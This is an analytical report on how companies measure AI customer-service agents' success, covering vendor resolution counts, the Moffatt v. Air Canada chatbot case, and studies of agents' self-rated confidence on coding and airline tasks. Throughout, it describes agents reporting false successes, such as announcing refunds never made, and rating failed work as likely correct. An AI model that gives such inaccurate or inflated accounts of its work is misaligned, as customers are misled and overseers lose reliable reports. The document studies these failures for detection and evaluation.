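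Intercom also charges $0.99 when Fin follows a company's written procedure and the procedure ends in a handoff to staff. Intercom calls this an "outcome" rather than a resolution. A company therefore can't use the number of charges on its bill to tell how often Fin solved the customer's problem.

### Why vendors count silence

A customer who asks how to change a delivery address and uses the answer to do so has no reason to write back, so a rule that counted only explicit confirmations would miss many real resolutions.

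Charging by result also gives the vendor a reason to solve cases, which charging per message would not. Intercom doesn't charge when a technical error stops a procedure or when the customer ignores a clarifying question. Zendesk gives up revenue on every conversation that its model classifies as unresolved. Companies can also apply a stricter count of their own, because Intercom reports confirmed and assumed resolution rates separately, and Zendesk shows which tier it assigned to each conversation and why.

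In its marketing, Zendesk criticises vendors that count a timed-out chat as a success. It gives five examples of false resolutions, including a customer who wants to cancel a flight for a refund and is only directed to the account settings. The criticism is fair, but all five examples involve an unhelpful reply, a failed handoff or no real request. None involves an agent that reports a refund it never made, which is much harder to notice from the text of the chat.

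One Intercom user's audits give the vendors some support. In the forum thread *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, evidueMaker (2026) asked whether anyone had checked Fin's resolutions against other records. One respondent, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, had audited Fin's resolutions a few times and typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling. The respondent thought Fin had given a good answer in nearly all of these, but the customer had ignored or disliked it.

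That would be well under 1% of conversations, compared with false successes in about 10% of the simulated airline and retail conversations. The figures aren't really comparable, because the simulated agents had to change bookings and orders, while the respondent mostly describes answers and instructions. The respondent also doesn't say how many conversations the audits covered, or whether anyone checked the company's records.

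The vendors have a conflict of interest because they count the resolutions they bill for. But at $0.99 per resolution, 100 wrongly counted cases cost the company only $99. The company will probably lose more if it treats the count as evidence of which cases went well.

### What silence can hide

Some silent customers have given up. Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025) studied this in text support with human staff in *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*. Some customers wrote a question while waiting in the queue and never replied after staff answered. The timestamps couldn't show whether these customers had left before the answer came or had read it and been satisfied. Across 17 companies, these uncertain cases made up 3% to 70% of conversations, with an average of 22%.

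At one US telecommunications company, Castellanos and colleagues used a classifier that also analyzed the text of the messages. It classified 52% of the uncertain customers, or about 13% of all customers, as having left without being helped. As far as the researchers know, all companies count such customers as served.

The rate probably doesn't apply to AI agents, which answer almost at once and so give customers less time to leave a queue. But the ambiguity remains, because a customer who closes the window in frustration leaves the same record as one who got what they needed. Intercom confirms that it charges for the frustrated customer's case unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the case over.

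Other customers come back through another channel. If a customer emails three days after a useless chat, the email starts a new conversation, so Intercom's reversal doesn't apply. Zendesk's older rules also counted one person's visits through several channels as separate interactions. Nobody in the forum thread could say how often this happens.

Mishandled cases are hardest to find when the customer believes a false answer. A customer who is wrongly told that a refund is on its way may well write "thanks" and leave, and the case then counts as a confirmed resolution. Asking for explicit confirmation therefore helps with customers who give up, but does little about false success. Another respondent in the thread makes the same point about agents that can issue refunds, and suggests comparing the agent's replies with the payment system's records.

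Zendesk's model check should catch many evasive or irrelevant replies. However, Zendesk says it evaluates the conversation text, and a false report of a refund can read exactly like a true one. The best judge in Advani's tests was only modestly better than guessing at telling them apart. Zendesk's judge may well be better, but Zendesk gives no error rate in its description of the check.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

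*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how long it can take to discover a wrong answer.

- **11 November 2022:** Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt booked a flight for the next day at $794.98.
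- **16 November:** Moffatt relied on the same answer and booked the return flight for $845.38.
- **17 November:** Moffatt applied for a partial refund. Emails with the airline over the following months did not produce one.
- **8 February 2023:** Three days after Moffatt emailed a screenshot of the chat, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative added that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.
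- **14 February 2024:** The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's statements, and that the chatbot's message had linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

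Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and in November 2022 the chatbot was probably not a language model. The decision also doesn't record whether the airline had counted the chat as resolved.

Moffatt's chat would probably have counted as resolved under today's commercial rules. Moffatt got a clear answer and, as far as the decision shows, asked the chatbot nothing more. Moffatt applied for the refund six days later, after a 72-hour window would have closed, and used a form rather than the chat. A model that read the conversation would have found the answer relevant and complete. It would have needed the bereavement policy as well to spot the mistake.

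The airline admitted the error 89 days after the chat. The error surfaced only because Moffatt had kept a screenshot and kept writing to the airline. A customer who accepted the refusal would have left no sign that the chatbot had been wrong. A company that relies on complaints to find mistakes therefore learns mainly about the ones that cost persistent customers money.

### How far the counts disagree

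Jovanović's *The AI resolution rate gap* shows how much the resolution rate depends on whether silent customers count as resolved. Jovanović writes for Outlearn, a small competitor of Fin and Zendesk, and used all 29,003 conversations that Outlearn's product handled between October 2025 and August 2026. The agent closed 45.9% of them without a person, and 5.7% went to staff. In the remaining 48.4%, the customer left or stopped after a quick answer. If all of these silent customers counted as resolved, the rate would be 94.3%.

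Outlearn has an interest in making its rivals' figures look inflated, and Jovanović says that 94.3% is a ceiling. The 45.9% counts every case that the agent closed, whether or not it was handled correctly. The true share of correctly handled cases could be below 45.9% if enough of those closings were wrong and few of the silent customers got what they needed.

Jovanović also read the public pages of twelve vendors in September 2026. Ten published a resolution rate, with headline figures from 60% to 98%, but only three defined a resolution and none said how many conversations the rate was based on. Fin reported an average of 76%, and Zendesk reported "up to 80%". Differences between such figures are very weak evidence of which agent is better.

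A vendor can also raise its rate without changing the agent at all. In May 2026, Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) told customers that their automated resolution rate might rise because it would now include contained resolutions:

$$\text{old rate} = \frac{\text{verified}}{\text{all conversations}} \qquad \text{new rate} = \frac{\text{verified} + \text{contained}}{\text{all conversations}}$$

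If a company has 1,000 conversations, of which 400 are verified and 200 contained, counting the contained ones raises its rate from 40% to 60%. The extra 200 are conversations that Zendesk's model did not confirm as resolved. Zendesk still charges only for the 400, so billing uses a stricter standard than the headline rate. Zendesk also recalculated up to two years of past figures, which keeps the trend consistent.

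The Commonwealth Bank of Australia had problems with a related measure, the number of calls that reach staff. In June 2025, it put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. The bot was meant to identify what callers wanted and pass them to a specialist where appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July, the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs.

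Commonwealth Bank had insisted that its bot was reducing calls by 2,000 a week, but later conceded that calls had risen, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, which cites the Australian Financial Review. Managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August, the bank reversed its decision to cut the 45 jobs. It told Information Age that its assessment of the jobs had been an "error" and "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The Finance Sector Union complains in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that the bank repeatedly refused to be open about its call volumes.

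The bank's two statements about calls could both be true if the bot took 2,000 calls a week off the staff while demand grew by more than that. The public accounts don't explain how the bank arrived at 2,000 or whether the callers who never reached a person got what they needed, so the case is weak evidence that the bot handled callers badly. However, a large company did plan job cuts around a count of avoided calls and then find that the workload had not fallen.

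### Other ways to learn the outcome

Companies have several other sources of evidence about closed cases. These sources differ in how long they take, how many cases they cover and which mistakes they miss.

| Signal | Delay | Coverage | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopened case | Hours to weeks | Customers who return to the same conversation | Misses customers who give up or use another channel |
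| Repeat contact on any channel | Days to weeks | Customers whom the company can match across its systems | Counts new problems as failures unless someone reads the cases |
| Reversed transaction | Days to months | Cases in which the agent changed something | Misses refunds that never started; customers also change their minds |
| Satisfaction survey | Minutes to days | Customers who answer | Measures how the customer feels, often before a mistake comes to light |
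| Audit of a random sample | As long as the review takes | A small share of cases, but of every kind | Depends on what reviewers can see and how they read the policy |

Counting repeat contacts across channels is probably the easiest way to improve on the vendors' own counts. In the procedure one respondent in the forum thread describes, the company exports Fin's resolved conversations and matches them with emails and calls by customer, because conversation numbers don't carry over between channels. It then flags anyone who made contact again within 72 hours, repeats the count for seven days, and reads a sample to separate old problems from new ones. Moffatt's refund application would have shown up in the seven-day count but not in the 72-hour one.

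A company can also check the agent's claims against the company's payment records. This needs no action from the customer and would find most refunds that the agent announced but never made. It wouldn't find a refund for the wrong item, because the payment exists. It also wouldn't have caught the error in Moffatt's case, where the chatbot misstated a policy and carried out no transaction.

Surveys can miss most cases. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) studied support chats with human staff, and 83.8% of the sessions had no survey result. Of the customers who answered, 68.1% gave four or five stars out of five, so sessions with a satisfied respondent made up only 11% of the total. Without knowing how the other customers felt, we can say only that between 11% and 95% were satisfied. A survey straight after the chat would also have reached Moffatt well before the airline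 refused the refund.

Random audits are the only signal in the table that doesn't depend on what customers do after the conversation. Reviewers can therefore find cases where the customer left happy but the refund never came, as long as they see the records and the policy as well as the transcript. But audit samples are small. If 10% of closings are bad, reviewers who audit 200 cases will find about 20 bad ones and can estimate the true rate as roughly 6–14%. That is enough to check an average but gives few examples for training a detector. Reviewers also disagree, as Im's two annotators often did about policy compliance.

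A sensible company would probably check every claimed transaction against its records, track repeat contact on all channels, and audit a random sample of cases a few weeks after closing to estimate how many mishandled cases the first two checks miss. This costs more than accepting the vendor's count of resolved cases, but a company that wants to use confidence scores to find mishandled cases needs to know which past cases it mishandled.

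### What a score learns from silence

Suppose a company skips this work and fits a confidence score to the resolution label it already has. Let $q$ be the chance that the agent handled a case correctly. Let $a$ be the chance that the customer goes silent after correct handling, and $b$ the chance after incorrect handling. The score then estimates

$$P(\text{silent}) = aq + b(1-q) = b + (a-b)\,q$$

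If correct handling makes silence much more likely, $a$ is well above $b$, and the score still ranks good cases above bad ones. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the score contains no information about $q$.

How $b$ compares with $a$ depends on the type of failure. When the agent admits it can't help, the customer usually asks for a person, so $b$ is low. But a customer who is falsely told that the problem is solved has no reason to object yet, so $b$ is about as high as $a$.

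For example, 1,000 cases might include 800 handled correctly, 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. If 90% of customers go silent after a correct case or a false success, and 10% after an honest failure, the best possible score for predicting silence is 90% for every correct case and false success, and 10% for every honest failure.

This score cannot distinguish false successes from correct closings, even though it looks good when the company checks it against the true outcomes. Of the 900 cases scored at 90%, 89% are correct. The expected calibration error is only 0.02, and the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC is above chance only because of the 100 cases in which the agent had already admitted failure. It is 0.5, which is chance level, when only false successes and correct closings are compared.

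The respondent who audited Fin's resolutions found that some customers came back because they disliked a correct answer. If customers dispute correct answers they dislike more often than false promises of a refund, a confidence score trained to count silence as a resolution will be higher for the false promises.

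## Asking agents whether they have succeeded

A company that doesn't know which of its past cases went wrong can still ask the agent, as each case closes, how likely it is to have handled the case correctly. Researchers have tested such estimates from coding agents and from agents on τ-bench's simulated airline desk. In both settings, most agents reported high confidence whether they had succeeded or failed.

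### Before, during and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected estimates at several points in the same coding tasks. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent must change a real software project, for example to fix a reported bug. The tasks require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. Automated tests determine whether the agent's proposed code change, or patch, works.

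A second agent, running on the same model as the first, made the estimates. It could read files, search the code and look through the project's history, but it couldn't run any code or tests. Kaddour and colleagues used it in four ways:

- Before the work, it saw only the task and the existing code.
- During the work, it saw the first agent's steps so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through.
- After the work, it reviewed the finished patch and estimated the chance that the patch was correct.
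- In a variant of this review, it had to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

Both agents run on the same model, so differences between their estimates come from what the second agent saw and how the question was worded. The review after the work is closer to a second opinion than to a self-report, because the reviewer sees the patch but not the steps that led to it.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
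|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| ECE before the work | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ECE after the work | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE after a bug search | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| AUROC before the work (95% interval) | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
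| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after a bug search | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

After finishing the work, every model gave estimates of its chance of success that averaged more than twice its actual success rate. In this standard review, 72% of the estimates for failed patches were 70% or higher.

The agents' estimates were less accurate than using each model's overall success rate as the estimate for every task, without looking at the patches. That baseline gives Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The standard reviews scored 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36, and the bug searches 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. This comparison is a little unfair, because the agents didn't know their success rates, and a company that does know them can correct the average estimate.

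Recalibration can't fix the ranking, though. The AUROCs range from 0.51 to 0.64, and only one of the seven published intervals lies entirely above 0.5 (Claude's after a bug search, and barely). The intervals are wide because the agents solved so few tasks (Gemini solved 22), so most are consistent with both a useless score and a moderately useful one.

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether models favour their own work by having GPT and Gemini review their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT rated its own patches higher, at 74% on average against 51% for Gemini's, but Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. On this small sample, a reviewer from another company is therefore not a dependable remedy.

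Asking all three models didn't help much either. In 87% of cases, they agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. Gemini predicted success almost every time, so when the models agreed, they nearly always all predicted success, and the agents failed most of those tasks.

### When a plausible patch raises confidence

For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than reviews made afterwards, even though the reviewer had more information. None of these differences is statistically significant. If there were no real difference and the three models' results were independent, the earlier estimates would still rank the tasks better for all three models about one time in eight.

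Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch draws the reviewer's attention to how reasonable it looks and away from how hard the task was. In their example, an agent had to let users of the web browser qutebrowser choose a new dark-mode policy that the underlying browser engine supports. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success. It had spotted the main risk, that the patch would need the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software the engine is built on, and the agent had no outside reference to look it up in.

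The reviewer then saw the patch, which added the new option and handled the relevant version of the engine. Its logic appeared sound. The reviewer estimated an 82% chance that the patch was correct, but it failed. Whether or not the name caused the failure, reading the patch could not have settled the reviewer's earlier doubt about it, because code looks just as tidy with a wrong name as with the right one.

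A support agent can go through the same sequence. If it isn't sure which of two orders a customer wants to return and picks one, the normal tool result that follows may well reassure whoever reads the trajectory, even though it doesn't show whether the agent picked the right order.

However, the averages give this explanation little support. If patches generally reassured the reviewer, estimates should be higher after the work than before it. GPT's rose by only about 3 percentage points, Claude's fell by about 3, and Gemini's fell by 22, from 99%. The qutebrowser case shows that a patch can reassure the reviewer, but this doesn't seem to be typical.

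### Confidence that falls during the work

Estimates made during the work dropped when tasks were going wrong, but they also dropped on successful tasks. This makes a drop less useful as a signal for staff to step in before the agent finishes.

| | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% | AUROC at the three points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (solved 35%) | 67% | 63% | 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (solved 22%) | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
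| Claude Opus 4.5 (solved 27%) | 58% | 37% | 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Confidence declined over the course of 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet", and found that the average estimates for solved and failed tasks stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence dropped more on the tasks it solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points), so a company that stepped in after large drops would have interrupted slightly more of the successful runs than of the failed ones.

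Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose to 0.64 by the halfway point. But there were only 22 solved tasks, so the uncertainty range extends down to about 0.5, which is chance.

These estimates also show that ECE can improve by coincidence. ECE was 0.19 for Claude at the halfway point and for GPT at the three-quarter mark, better than either model achieved after the work, even with the bug search. Yet their AUROCs at those points were 0.52 and 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Claude's ECE was low because its average estimate, which was falling from 58% to 17%, happened to be near the success rate of 27% at the halfway point.

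### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

The standard prompt asks the reviewer for the probability that the patch is correct. The alternative first tells the reviewer that its job is to find problems, then instructs it to explore the surrounding code, look for flaws such as unhandled edge cases, and report them before giving a probability. This wording is meant to counteract the tendency of reviewers who start by asking whether a patch is correct to collect reasons for saying yes.

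Asking the reviewer to look for bugs worked well on a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. Search results were supposed to include an identifier from Project Runeberg, and the patch added one line to the list of fields that the software fetches by default. The standard reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success because the new line matched the way the catalogue handles other identifiers. The bug-seeking reviewer found that a later function, which assembles the response, still left the identifier out. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch did fail.

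Across all tasks, the bug-finding prompt lowered expected calibration error for all three models, but it took 23 steps and cost $0.52 per task, compared with 13 steps and $0.23.

The prompt could lower ECE in two ways. It could lower the estimates for bad patches in particular, which would help someone find them. Or it could lower every estimate by the same amount, which improves calibration only because all the estimates were too high to begin with. Kaddour and colleagues distinguished the two by comparing how much the estimates dropped on solved and failed tasks.

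| | Drop on solved tasks | Drop on failed tasks | AUROC, standard review | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, the bug-search prompt just lowered all the scores. Platt scaling, a simple form of recalibration that fits a curve from scores to observed outcomes, corrected them far better. It reduced the ECE of GPT's standard reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the fitted curve is probably almost flat. Nearly every patch would then score close to 35%, which would give staff very little help in choosing which ones to check.

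For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, so the prompt may have helped the models find real faults. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). A larger test would be worth running because Claude's improvement from 0.55 to 0.64 would be useful if confirmed.

Kaddour and colleagues also combined the estimate made before the work with the one from the standard review. Taking the lower of the two improved calibration, reducing ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude. Taking the higher made calibration worse but gave the best AUROCs in the study for these models, 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, compared with 0.57 and 0.54 for the lower estimate. A company that compared the rules only by ECE would therefore have chosen the one that was worse at ranking the patches, though the samples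 are too small to recommend either rule.

### From coding to customer service

The size of the overconfidence doesn't generalize to support. These agents failed about two thirds to three quarters of their tasks, while recent models pass most airline cases, which leaves less room for confidence to exceed the success rate. Whether lowering every estimate helps also depends on the success rate. If an agent handles 80% of cases correctly and reports 85% confidence on average, a prompt that lowers its estimates by 13 points brings the average to 72%, which is 8 points too low instead of 5 points too high.

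A code reviewer also has more of the relevant evidence than a reviewer on a support desk. In the OpenLibrary case, anyone who looked far enough through the files could find the fault. A bug-seeking reviewer on a support desk could look up the order and find that the second exchange failed, or find a policy clause that rules out the refund. But if the customer meant the other pair of headphones and never made this clear, the records will not show it.

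Suspicious reviewers can also reject correct work. In Im's test, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected most of the correct conversations once it had the policy. A prompt that demands faults could push a reviewer in the same direction, particularly with a long policy in which some rule always seems to apply. The small drops on solved coding tasks for Gemini and Claude are mildly encouraging, but they may not carry over to support cases, because reviewing a patch doesn't require interpreting a refund policy.

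Finished work that looks right is hard to judge without a decisive test, and that difficulty probably does carry over to customer support, since most support agents can't run such a test at the end of a case. A bug-finding prompt is also easy to try, as long as the company judges it by whether it separates well-handled cases from mishandled ones.

### Asking airline agents directly

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents' self-reports on customer service tasks. They evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on the 26 clean airline tasks from τ-bench. They also tested each model on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that an assistant answers by browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps.

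In this study the agent rated its own work. As soon as it finished a task, it received a further prompt with its whole conversation still in view. For the airline tasks, the prompt told it to consider the following:

- whether it had met any errors;
- whether it had been able to complete all the necessary steps;
- how clear the task was;
- how reliable its information and tools were;
- whether it was uncertain about anything else.

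The agent then had to reply with a single number from 0 to 100. The prompt explained the scale in bands, from "very uncertain, likely incorrect" for 0–20 up to "very confident" for 81–100. If the reply contained no usable number, the software based the score on the count of errors during the task.

Rabanser and colleagues chose self-reports because they consider the alternatives impractical for typical users of commercial models.

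The prompt is better at catching some failures than others. An agent that ran into errors or gave up halfway will find a reason on the list to lower its score. But an agent that refunded the wrong item ran into no errors and completed every step it thought necessary. Only the question about clarity might make it less confident, and only if it noticed the ambiguity.

### How much of the problem comes from wrong answer keys

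The faulty tasks in the full airline set inflate overconfidence. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* tested the model on all 50 tasks at a very high reasoning setting. The model passed 52% of its attempts, with an ECE of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.62. On the 26 clean tasks, it passed 68%, with an ECE of 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.75, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

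This model's AUROC rose by an unusual amount. In Princeton's figures for the 13 agents in the project's earlier tables, average AUROC rose only from 0.55 on the full set to 0.56 on the clean set, while average accuracy rose from 44% to 62% and average ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.32.

Removing the faulty tasks cut the apparent calibration error by almost a third but left the average AUROC unchanged. This mostly rules out wrong answer keys as the reason for the low AUROCs on the full set. The agents were poor at recognising their own failures, though some mistakes may remain in the 26 tasks.

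### Two years of models

The next table shows how agents released over two years did on the clean airline tasks. The figures for Google's models come from *Provider*. The others come from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and from *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Agent | Release | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | AUROC |
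|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 21% | 0.67 | 88% | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 72% | 0.23 | 95% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 59% | 0.40 | 99% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60% | 0.27 | 87% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 82% | 0.17 | 99% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79% | 0.11 | 90% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 81% | 0.19 | 100% | 0.52 |

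Calibration has clearly improved, from an ECE of 0.67 to between 0.11 and 0.19 for the newest three. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that newer training methods have become better at tempering overconfidence. The fifth column points to a simpler reason. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so

$$\text{average confidence} \le \text{accuracy} + \text{ECE}$$

and the two sides are equal if the agent is overconfident at every level of confidence. Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence in all the agents on these tasks, so the sums in the table are probably close to the real averages. Claude 3 Haiku's average confidence would then have been about 88%, and GPT-5.5's about 90%. The agents were about as confident in 2024 as in 2026. They succeed far more often now, so the same confidence is less wrong.

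Rising accuracy can't be the whole explanation for every model. Rabanser and colleagues single out the newer Claude models as better calibrated than the rest, and on GAIA they found Claude Opus 4.7 consistently underconfident. Rising accuracy alone could produce that underconfidence only if the model's confidence had stayed below its success rate. The way these models state their confidence has probably changed too.

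Gemini 3.5 Flash is the clearest example of an agent with a relatively low calibration error whose confidence barely distinguishes success from failure. An agent that passed 81% of its attempts and reported 100% confidence every time would have an ECE of 0.19, a Brier score of 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash's figures are 0.19, 0.18 and 0.52, so it must have reported something very close to 100% on nearly every case, much as Gemini 3 Pro did before starting the coding tasks. Its ECE is lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.40, but its confidence is no more useful for finding a mishandled booking.

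### Whether newer models recognise their failures

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which presents the study's results online, describes calibration as improving and discrimination as stagnating. But in the paper's results, discrimination has generally improved in recent models on the airline tasks, while on GAIA it hasn't improved noticeably and has worsened in some of the latest models.

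The results also differ by provider. On the airline tasks, the AUROC rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5, but fell from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.57 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.5 Flash did no better than 2.5 Flash. On GAIA, the ranking is also worse for Google's two newer models, although their calibration is better.

| Agent on GAIA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 0.37 | 0.77 |
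| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79% | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Averaged over both benchmarks, Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest success rate of the 15 agents, 80%. It also has the lowest AUROC, 0.54, tied with an agent that succeeds only 28% of the time. A company that chose its agent by success rate would have got almost no warning of failures from the agent's confidence scores.

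GPT-5.5's 0.72 is the best result among the airline agents in the table, but it is based on few failures. Its published accuracy is consistent with 62 successes and 16 failures in 78 attempts, or three attempts at each of the 26 tasks, although the paper describes five. If all attempts were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.59 to 0.85, which overlaps with GPT-5.2's interval of about 0.44 to 0.70. The real uncertainty is larger because repeated attempts at the same task are not independent.

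In a more practical test, Rabanser and colleagues removed the cases in which an agent was least confident and checked whether its accuracy on the rest rose. For most models on the airline tasks, the result was indistinguishable from removing cases at random, with a modest benefit only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. The lack of a clear benefit for GPT-5.5 is hard to reconcile with its AUROC of 0.72, unless the sample is too small to show one.

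If the 0.72 is right, it would be somewhat useful to a support desk. If a fifth of cases fail, and the scores of good and bad cases follow bell curves of equal width, staff who review the fifth of cases with the lowest scores would find about 41% of the failures. At Gemini 3.5 Flash's 0.52, they would find about 22%, compared with 20% in a random sample of the same size.

Rabanser and colleagues think the airline tasks may be easier to assess because there are fewer possible actions and because the simulated customer's reactions give the agent a clue. If an agent's confidence falls mainly when the customer objects, low scores will mostly go to cases the customer already knows are wrong. A customer who believes the refund is on its way gives no such clue, so the AUROC for false successes alone could be well below 0.72. Testing this would require separate figures for false successes and honest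 failures.

Stronger models have come out since these tests. Princeton University had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 when it added the latest results, and the 15 agents don't include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Sol. The newer models' calibration on service tasks is likely to look better as their success rates rise. In Yano and colleagues' telecom tests, Claude Fable 5 passed 99% of attempts, so it would have been almost perfectly calibrated if it had given its confidence as 99% every time. It is much harder to predict how well newer models will pick out their own failures, because on the airline tasks this ability appears to have improved between two GPT versions and declined between two Gemini versions.

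## How tools and training raise an agent's confidence

The airline agents were about as confident in 2026 as in 2024, although they failed much less often. Experiments on smaller models suggest that agents can stay confident when they are wrong because some tools make them surer of wrong answers, and because common training methods reward them for guessing or for sounding certain.

### Search makes wrong answers more confident

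Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested how tools change stated confidence. They ran one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three set-ups:

- The model answered from memory, with no tools.
- It had a tool and instructions for using it.
- It had the tool and had also gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward.

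The tool was either a search engine, for factual questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, or a Python interpreter, for maths problems from the AIME competition and the MATH-500 set. Xuan and colleagues averaged the model's confidence in each set-up over the questions it got wrong in all three, so that the averages covered the same questions.

| Questions | Tool | Accuracy (no tool / tool / tool and training) | Confidence when wrong, no tool | With tool | With tool and training |
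|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 16% / 34% / 43% | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 19% / 22% / 27% | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12% / 4% / 18% | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 16% / 6% / 20% | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63% / 49% / 77% | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. The differences between the first and last set-ups are statistically significant.

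Xuan and colleagues attribute this to what each tool returns when something is wrong. A faulty program often crashes with an error message, but a search engine nearly always returns something, even if the results don't answer the question. They think the agent then assumes it has checked its answer because it ran a search, and mistakes a passage that shares words with the question for supporting evidence.

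An older result fits this. In *SMARTCAL* (2024), a model tended to state the same confidence, 80%, whenever it had used the search tool.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, though, because the search agent answered factual questions while the code agent solved maths problems. Confidence in the maths answers also started at 97%, which left it little room to rise. On MATH-500, giving the untrained model a code interpreter cut its accuracy from 63% to 49%, so it was probably using the tool badly. Some of its lost confidence may reflect how often its programs crashed. A better test would give the same questions to agents with each kind of tool.

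Code also helped less than the contrast suggests, since the trained agent was still 87–89% confident in its wrong maths answers. The measure covers only wrong answers, so it can't show whether either tool made confidence a better guide to which answers were right.

### Searching the help centre and reading back the order

Xuan and colleagues didn't test support agents, so applying their distinction to a support desk is an inference.

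A help-centre search looks like the riskier kind of tool. For example, when a customer asks about returning a discounted item, the search may bring up the general returns article, with no sign that discounted items have a separate rule. Reading the order record back after a change is more like running code, because if a refund call failed, the agent can see that the order's status hasn't changed.

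Which kind a tool is depends on whether its result would look different if the agent were wrong, not on the type of software. Xuan and colleagues group API queries (requests to another program) with search, and SQL (a language for querying databases) with code, but a support agent's order lookup is often an API query that runs SQL. Looking up an order before a change gives the agent information, while the same lookup afterwards can show that the statement "Your refund has been processed" is false.

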